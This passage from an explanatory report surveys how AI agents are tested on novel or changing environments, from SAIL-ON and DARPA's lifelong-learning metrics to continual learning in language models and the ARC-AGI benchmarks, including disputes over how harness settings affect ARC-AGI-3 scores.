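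*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) classifies changes by their effect on the length of the best solution: a barrier makes it longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta leaves it the same. This describes the task well, but not how much trouble the agent will have with it. For example, if an agent suddenly moves two squares per step instead of one, the change counts as a shortcut because the best route takes fewer steps, but the agent may overshoot every turn it has learned.

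Another approach is to measure the whole domain. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, distinguish complexity, which describes the domain's space of possibilities, from difficulty, the challenge a specific novelty poses within it. They hoped that complexity would help predict difficulty. They also separate intrinsic complexity, which belongs to the domain, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent. A follow-up, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the difference with a rock in a robot's path, which matters to a vacuum cleaner but not to a bulldozer.

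The follow-up proposes three measures:

- Dimensionality is the size of the space of possibilities.
- Sparsity, for games, is the share of possible action sequences that lead to success.
- Diversity is the variety of elements or outcomes, calculated as entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability.

For games, one measure of dimensionality is game-tree complexity. If a player has b options at each step and a game lasts d steps, there are b^d possible sequences, and the measure is the logarithm of that number:

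game-tree complexity = log₁₀(b^d) = d × log₁₀ b

The pogo-stick task has about 43 options per step, and agents take about 500 steps, which gives about 10⁸¹⁷ possible sequences of choices. Monopoly, with 12 options per turn and 120 turns, has about 10¹³⁰. But Monopoly has more possible states, roughly 10⁸⁰ compared with 10⁶⁰ for the pogo-stick task, so which task is more complex depends on the measure.

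It also depends on what counts as a step. Doctor and colleagues leave out a command that takes the Polycraft agent straight to any spot. Including it raises the number of options to about 1,300 and shortens the plan to about 60 actions. This lowers the pogo-stick figure from 817 to about 190, although the task is the same. They call their description of this task subjective.

In their most telling test, Doctor and colleagues compared ordinary CartPole with a version in which gravity was about 25 times as strong, a change that roughly halves the performance of a deep Q-network. Sparsity barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.112. The diversity of the cart's and pole's movements fell by 14%, which would suggest a simpler task. The measures did reflect the difference between two-dimensional and three-dimensional CartPole, where sparsity dropped to 0.054. They can therefore distinguish some domains,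 but they missed a change within a domain that greatly affected the agent's performance.

In practice, researchers find out how hard a change is by running agents on it. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023), for example, evaluates changes to Monopoly by how much they alter a baseline agent's win rate. This measures the difficulty for that one agent, and only after it has played the changed game.

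### Why the results give no growth rate

To measure growth, researchers need either the same test given at different times or a way to convert scores between tests, and SAIL-ON had neither. Each of its three major evaluations added domains and types of novelty. According to the first of the two complexity papers, by Doctor and colleagues, the first phase covered changes to objects, the second added other agents, actions, relations and interactions, and the third added rules, goals and events.

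A later score could therefore be lower because the test was harder, or higher because the new changes happened to suit the agent. In Monopoly, if one year's test had used only hard class novelties and the next year's only medium-difficulty attribute novelties, the same agent would have gone from 29% to 94% without improving, and its ability would seem to have tripled in a year.

A good measure of difficulty could have corrected for this. Without one, the evaluators could have rerun the first year's agents on each new set of changes, which would at least have shown whether newer agents were better. Testing newer agents on the old changes would have been less useful, because developers who had seen those changes could have prepared for them. Even with reruns, three evaluations in four years would be too few to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

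### Language-model agents and hidden changes

SAIL-ON's agents predate today's AI agents, which are built on large language models. Apparently no one has published results for language-model agents on the program's own hidden changes. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on ordinary Angry Birds. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved 41% of levels, compared with 65% for non-expert people. The rules never changed, so the test did not measure how well the models handle novelty.

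Among newer tests that use hidden changes in other settings, the terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues, described in the first section, come closest to SAIL-ON's design. To find out why hidden changes lowered success so much, the researchers also ran a version whose instructions disclosed the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change, and the rest from having to work around it.

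Diagnosis seems to matter more here than characterization did in SAIL-ON. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy after noticing a change far more often than Grok-4.20 did, and it also identified the cause more often, in 79% of attempts against 55%. The two findings are compatible because diagnosis in this study meant finding the specific fault, such as a folder that no longer accepts files, which is far more useful than a general label. Resilience was also of little use on the altered tasks, since the old solution never worked on them.

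More thinking time helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 42% at its low reasoning setting to 62% at its high one. But Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting and slightly worse at the high one.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well agents learn unfamiliar rules, using text games such as one where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between rounds while the rules stay the same. Agents can learn more slowly in these games, even though what they have learned still applies. The best human players scored higher than the best agent, tried more varied actions and recovered more often from setbacks.

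*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a hidden rule that changes without warning. An agent chooses among four levels of intervention in a simulated case, such as one from healthcare or cybersecurity. The rule determines which level is best, and the agent can investigate it by trying out invented cases. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and a second factor reverses its effect. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 62. Most of the eight were small or low-cost models, so stronger ones might do better.

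The number of experiments each model ran did not explain the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 cases on average and scored 53, while Gemini-3.8-Flash tried 88. The four highest-scoring models ranked in the same order at identifying what had changed, but a generally stronger model would probably do better on both measures.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which nothing changed. Scores rose by only 6 points on average, from about 37, and GPT-6 Sol's score barely moved. Most of these models' errors came from failing to work out the original rule, before any adaptation was needed.

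## Learning through a sequence of changes

SAIL-ON tested agents on one change at a time. A system used over a long period faces many changes in a row and must learn from each without losing what it learned before. Researchers call this continual or lifelong learning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the current examples. If all of those examples come from a new task, nothing prevents the changes from ruining the network's performance on older tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

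A hypothetical network with two weights, a and b, shows how learning a new task can undo an earlier one. The network takes two inputs, x and y, and its output is a × x + b × y. The first task is to output 2 when x and y are both 1. If both weights start at 0, training raises them equally, to 1. The second task is to output 0 when x is 1 and y is 0. Only a affects that output, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The network now outputs 1 on the first task instead of 2.

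The network could have done both tasks with the weights a = 0 and b = 2. Training on both sets of examples together would have found those weights, but the second round of training included no examples of the first task.

*Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) surveys the usual remedies for forgetting. Some methods penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. Others save a few old examples and replay them alongside the new ones, or train a second network to generate imitations of old examples. Another approach reserves separate weights for each task. This prevents nearly all forgetting, but the system must know which task an input belongs to in order to choose the right weights.

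### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program

DARPA started its Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) program in 2018. Baker, New and colleagues explain in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) that a lifelong learner had to keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, use its experience of one task to do better on others, and continue to do so over a long lifetime with limited memory and time. Five teams built systems for different simulators, including one for driving and the strategy game StarCraft II.

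The tests alternated between learning blocks, in which the system trained on one task, and evaluation blocks, in which it attempted every task with learning switched off. In the "condensed" schedule, each version of a task appeared once, in a block long enough to master it. The "dispersed" schedule split the same amount of training into three shorter blocks and shuffled the order of the tasks each time.

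The program used five measures. Two of them compare the system with a single-task expert, which trains on only one task.

| Measure | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later score on a learned task − score just after its latest training | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an untrained task after learning another / score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a learned task after learning another / score before | 1 |
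| Relative performance | Total score during training / expert's total over the same amount of training | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (System's peak score / expert's peak) × (expert's training needed to peak / system's) | 1 |

In a hypothetical example, a system learns to drive a car and then to ride a motorcycle. Evaluators score both skills out of 100.

| Time of test | Car | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
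| Before any training | 10 | 10 |
| After learning the car | 80 | 20 |
| After learning the motorcycle | 72 | 90 |

Performance maintenance for the car is 72 − 80 = −8, so the system has forgotten a little. Backward transfer from the motorcycle to the car is 72 / 80 = 0.9. Forward transfer from the car to the motorcycle is 20 / 10 = 2.

Suppose the system also averages 66 points during its motorcycle training, while a motorcycle expert averages 60. Its relative performance is 66 / 60 = 1.1. If it peaks at 90 after 400 attempts and the expert peaks at 100 after 600, its sample efficiency is (90 / 100) × (600 / 400) = 1.35. The system learns faster than the expert but reaches a slightly lower peak.

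The table below gives average results for one system from each team.

| Simulated task | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding household objects | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Identifying vehicles and road signs from a drone | 0.6 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Driving a car or motorcycle | −0.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
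| Exploring an open world | −4.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Playing StarCraft II | −3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 16.2 |

Of 18 configurations of these systems, 13 passed the threshold for forward transfer and only 3 passed the one for performance maintenance. (The paper gives conflicting totals for the five measures combined, 52 of 90 in one place and 45 of 85 in another.) The maintenance figure makes forgetting look more common than it was. A system had to score significantly above zero to pass, so one that kept every skill unchanged would have failed. The driving system, for example, failed with an average loss of 0.2 points.

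The size of a transfer score means little. In the invented example, a forward transfer of 2 came from a rise of only 10 points out of 100. Like SAIL-ON's formulas, these ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, but Baker and colleagues shifted the raw scores away from zero to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. A score above 1 still shows that one task helped with another.

The household team made clear progress on forgetting. Over three evaluations, its performance maintenance rose from −60.1 to −14.0 to 4.4, after it replaced a method based on extra internal rewards with methods designed to protect old skills. These scores can't be used to calculate a doubling time because they start below zero.

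Protecting old skills too strongly can also hurt performance. The driving team's system resisted changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. When the team cut this resistance to a tenth of its usual strength in the dispersed schedule, relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07. The likely reason is that the system had been preserving skills it had only half learned in the short training blocks. But sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23.

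### Recognising which task an input belongs to

Kim and colleagues prove what a system needs to learn new classes of things in stages. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022), which DARPA partly funded, contains an earlier version of the proof.

Suppose a system first learns to tell cats from dogs, and later learns to tell cars from buses. It then sees a photo of a cat, and nobody tells it which of the two tasks applies. The probability it gives to "cat" is

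P(cat) = P(cat, if the photo shows an animal) × P(the photo shows an animal)

If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. The product is close to 1 when both factors are, and it can never exceed either one. A good result therefore requires both good prediction within each task and good identification of the task, and the two together are enough. The formal proof uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which turns the product into a sum of two errors.

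Kim and colleagues then show that identifying the task amounts to novelty detection. Each task can have a detector that estimates whether an input belongs to it, and dividing each estimate by the sum of all the estimates gives the probability of each task. If the animal detector gives the cat photo 0.9 and the vehicle detector gives it 0.1, the animal task gets a probability of 0.9. If the vehicle detector also gives it 0.9, the animal task gets only 0.5, and P(cat) falls to 0.45. The system can still tell cats from dogs as well as before, but it fails because the vehicle detector did not reject a photo from outside its task.

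These detectors only have to reject inputs from other tasks the system has learned, so a system can do well on a standard test of continual learning and still fail to recognize when an input is new. Handling a photo of a tree would require a further category for things the system has never learned, and Kim and colleagues extend the theorem to cover this case.

In SAIL-ON, by contrast, good performance did not depend directly on detecting the change. The two findings are compatible because a classifier has to label its input, while a game-playing agent can choose a good move without detecting the change. The theorem also covers only what a trained classifier must achieve, not how to train it.

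### Updating a language model's weights

Companies usually don't update a language model's weights for individual users after releasing it. The model can still use information in its context, the text it is given, but it loses that information when the context is cleared. To make learning last, developers can update the weights, or save information outside the model and supply it again later.

Small language models forget much of what they learn from successive updates. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. A test question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

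When the training repeated each fact in the same words, the 4-billion-parameter model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. It correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the later training was repetitive, and 44% to 48% when it was varied. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference.

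Some of the forgotten knowledge remained in the model, which had partly lost the ability to use it. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it usually still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training. A median of 69% of the initial increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Models that write their own training material also forget what they learned earlier. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) found that performance on earlier material declined gradually as updates accumulated, although the model had not been trained to retain it.

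The most reliable remedy, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), is rehearsal, which gives the model access to old data during new training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that after five later updates, retention of the first task was 19.3% without rehearsal and 84.8% with it. But the rehearsed model recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all of them at once. The updates also damaged abilities the model already had, lowering its score by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three other tests.

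### Keeping notes and long contexts

Saved text doesn't change the model's weights, but it may not fit in the context. Coding assistants often deal with this by summarizing a long conversation and continuing from the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated summaries with nightly training on ten simulated software projects, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Each summary was about a sixth as long as the text it replaced, and new work followed it. For the nightly training, another model extracted facts from the conversations and wrote practice examples about them.

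| Questions about | No information | After three summaries | After training, no context | Full original conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 32% | 62% | 94% | 91% |
| Corrections of past mistakes | 9% | 36% | 75% | 93% |
| Facts about the project | 8% | 32% | 78% | 89% |
| All questions | 12% | 37% | 80% | 90% |

Most of the loss came with the first summary, when accuracy fell from 90% to 43%. Training preserved far more, but the comparison favours it because each night's training started afresh and covered every conversation so far. The model therefore never had to learn new material on top of old. The study did not measure damage to the model's general abilities or test an assistant that keeps its old conversations in files and searches them.

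*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models in six areas. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

To separate learning from general skill, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience:

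normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalized gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it kept the full history in its context. Its gain was only 18.2% when it relied on its own notes.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that a full context works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results are more mixed. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, a system that saves and retrieves short memories, gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for the full context. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 9.4% from notes and 6.2% from the full context, although the margins of error overlap. *EvoMemBench* (2026), which compares 15 memory methods, also finds that long contexts are highly competitive, and that memory systems help most when tasks are difficult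 or the current context lacks the necessary information.

A model can have its full history in context and still use it poorly. GPT-5.4 had its full history but showed almost no benefit from earlier experience on the first problem after a change. Its gains came from practice within each stage. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how tasks that share a context can interfere with each other even though the weights stay the same.

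*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels. The agents can keep notes and reusable procedures, but their weights don't change. When agents had one chance to revise failed work, Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of all levels. It passed the first level in 86% of the series and all five levels in 23%.

This drop is not evidence of forgetting, because an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. On the later levels it reached, Opus 5 still passed between 66% and 85%. Nor do the scores show how much its notes helped, since the researchers did not run the same agents with their memory erased between series. The software around a model, known as its harness, did make a large difference. The same six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another. (Memory settings also affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, covered in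 the next section.)

### Whether context can replace changes to the weights

Dennis and colleagues call carrying summaries forward "a workaround, not learning". They argue that months of work will outgrow any context and that summaries lose too much of that work. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) adds that models can miss distant information even when it fits, and proposes training them to write useful context into their weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) agrees that longer contexts are not enough, but it treats weights as only one of several places to store experience and puts more emphasis on how agents organize and use what they store.

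This dispute is partly about the meaning of "learning". *Continual Learning Exam* counts saved notes as learning if they improve later work, and a user who wants an assistant to stop repeating a mistake will probably not care where it stores the correction. The practical questions are how much of what it learns the system retains and how much that costs.

When the relevant information fits in the context, leaving it there usually works better than updating the model's weights. The small model in Dennis and colleagues' study answered 90% of questions with the full conversation in context, and 80% after training. Using context also avoids the damage to general abilities that *In-Cell Learning* found. The case for weight updates is stronger once the information no longer fits, since Dennis and colleagues' summaries lost more than half of it. But their model relearned everything each night, which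 would take more compute as the history grew.

No one seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would give two copies of a leading model the same months of work, update the weights of one, let the other keep searchable notes, and then test both on old tasks, new tasks and general abilities. Asawa and colleagues tested leading models but no weight updates, while the studies of weight updates by O'Neill and Dennis used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A full context is a good substitute for new weights over short periods, but it remains unproven over months of work.

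## Puzzles and games never seen before: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns from very little experience, since a system that retains everything it learns may still learn slowly. The leading AI models now score near the maximum on all three tests in the series. On the third, scores rose to that level from under 1% in less than eight months. People disagree about how much of that rise came from the models and how much from the software around them.

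### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. In simplified form, for a system that reaches a set level of skill at each task,

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The difficulty of generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covered.

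Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence on this view, because developers can increase it with more data or more built-in rules. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar board game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would rank as equals in a tournament, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a large language model, because that would require measuring all the relevant knowledge it picked up in training. The ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem by keeping both terms in the denominator small. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. Solving it should require only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. People have this knowledge, so AI results can be compared with theirs.

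### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In an invented example, each input grid contains several grey shapes, and each output grid contains only the largest of them, in blue. The test-taker gets a new input with different shapes and must produce the output. People take about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its third test.

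The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. This method starts with a library of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to one shape. The computer tries combinations of operations until one turns every example input into its output, then applies that combination to the new input. The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. The search also fails if a puzzle's rule needs an operation that is missing from the library. Even so, program search dominated the competitions for the next three years.

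Larger language models helped little. Chollet noted, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Two methods that adapt to each puzzle while solving it did much better.

One was test-time training, which the best entry in the 2024 competition used to score 53.5%. The system makes extra practice examples from the puzzle's own pairs, for instance by rotating them or swapping colours, and briefly trains a neural network on them before answering. This updates the network's weights, as in the previous section, but the system can discard the update after the puzzle, so any forgetting it causes does no harm.

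The other was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit for computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that both tests used 100 private puzzles. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training. o3 clearly improved on GPT-4o, though an unknown part of the gain came from practice with the format.

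The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so a solver may have to apply several in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The winning team in the 2025 competition, NVARC, reached 24% by training a small model on artificially generated puzzles and adding test-time training. The team spent $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

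*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that competition, says the year's main development was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. The company Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, then ran the program, checked it and fixed its errors. According to The Decoder, an observer objected that this might not transfer to real problems, and Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the system behind it was general.

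Refinement loops are still a form of program search, but a language model suggests programs that are likely to work, instead of a computer trying every combination. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger measured how far search gets without any neural network. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, more than either scored alone.

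Leading commercial models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. Competition entries took a few months longer to pass 90% because they have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target in the results announced in December. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top entry that combined the earlier methods. Several copies of an open-source language model each write and test programs in separate workspaces, while another agent inspects and revises their answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, so much of the work went into compressing it to fit the permitted hardware. The system scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

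Both grid tests are now close to saturation. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's list of verified scores, contains ten entries from June to November 2026 that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It can use some or all of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, and nothing moves between its turns. The official prompt says only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it must reply with its next action. The model has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning.

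The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each environment has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The rules are unfamiliar at the start, but they don't suddenly change the way SAIL-ON's did. An agent has to build a model of a new world, which is a different task from noticing that an old model has stopped working.

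To check that each environment was new, the designers considered whether one program could solve two environments and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If the separate programs had 300 and 500 lines, for example, a single program of 400 lines or fewer would show that the games were too similar. This method compares the environments only with one another. Whether they are new to a particular model also depends on its training data, which the foundation cannot inspect.

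The foundation also tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate environments, with ten people trying each one. It considered an environment only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments refers to this threshold and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The baseline for scoring is also stronger than a typical player. For each level, the foundation uses the median number of actions taken, counting only people who completed the level. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

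### Scoring a level

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

(The paper's formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow up to 132%, but the text gives a limit of 115%.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

In an invented level, the first frame contains a blue square, a yellow outline and a striped patch. The agent presses a key and the square moves up, so the agent seems to control it. The agent steers the square into the outline, which looks like the goal, but the level continues. While exploring further, it moves the square across the striped patch, and the square turns yellow. It then tries the outline again, and the level ends after a total of 50 actions. The human baseline, which also includes exploration, is 40 actions,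 so the agent's score is (40 / 50)² = 64%.

Later levels carry more weight. In an environment with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The level above could be the second of these:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0% |
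| 4 | 50 | Not solved | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 60 | Not reached | 0% | 0% |

The agent scores 20% for the environment, although it completed three of the five levels. A further rule caps the score at the combined weight of the completed levels, here 40%, so an agent can't make up for failing the hard levels by finishing the easy ones quickly. The final score is the average over all environments.

Squaring the ratio penalises waste heavily. An agent that completes everything but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and halving its actions would take it to 100%. The score can therefore rise steeply once a model is able to finish the games at all. (A later section explains why a percentage like this cannot show exponential growth.)

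Counting actions also changed which methods did well. In a preview competition in 2025, a program called StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried them. Scarfe, who interviewed its developers for a podcast, said that this method was brute force and that its performance collapsed once the organisers began scoring action efficiency.

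### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on the 55 "semi-private" environments, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories.

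| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's own list confirms the provider-adapter scores. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal, and other reports put Fable 5.2's standard score at about 79%. The ranking depends on the harness, since GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 with the adapter but lower without it.

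Progress was also fast in the competition for open-source systems that run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which uses different games. Its agents test ideas about the rules with short runs of actions, then record confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. During a game, it learns only through these files and the model's context, and the model's weights don't change.

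Action efficiency does not measure cost. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per environment. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 per session of about nine environments, plus $5 for each one they solved, or at most about $21 per environment.

### What the harness contributes

In spring 2026 the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It concluded that recurring reasoning errors kept both models' scores below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then examined its own model's games and found another cause of the low score, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

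The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long.

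On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it compared the same model on the same games, so the settings are a convincing explanation for the increase. OpenAI didn't score the two changes separately, which makes it hard to tell which mattered more.

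The foundation replied that standardised settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder. In September, however, it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

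TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's high score was due to the harness. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models had used different harnesses. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

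OpenAI says the standard harness understates the models' ability. Its models train with their earlier reasoning available, and customers use them that way too. The figures in the table fit this account. Thinking harder each turn helps Astra a lot when its earlier reasoning is discarded, probably because it has to redo that reasoning, but makes almost no difference when the reasoning is kept.

OpenAI's explanation is the better one for the adapter, because the adapter contains no strategy or information about the games. In Chollet's terms, it adds nothing to the model's priors and only stops the model from losing its experience. Memory alone cannot explain Astra's result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with both settings on, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games.

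TNW's argument applies better to harnesses that contain a human strategy. In an early trial, the foundation had researchers build harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could follow the researchers' method, which suited some games, but much of the insight came from the researchers.

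*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general strategy. Its harness, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, partly because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% in the official harness, could evidently play most of these games once it had a good method.

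Such methods may matter less as models improve. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won a mid-2026 prize with a small model that writes code, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its system. The team credited better base models and the ability to process images. ARC Prize had predicted in March that the most general harness ideas would end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning did with OpenAI's o1.

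### What Astra did, and whether it is general

ARC Prize's analysis suggests that Astra had learned to do something like Schema's method without being told to. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. In one game it noted the level, the orientation of a central hub, the lengths of the moving parts, and which control performed each operation. On 96% of levels it took fewer actions than the median human tester.

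OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation did not agree. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called Astra impressive and felt vindicated, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to perform best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed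 little about how the system works.

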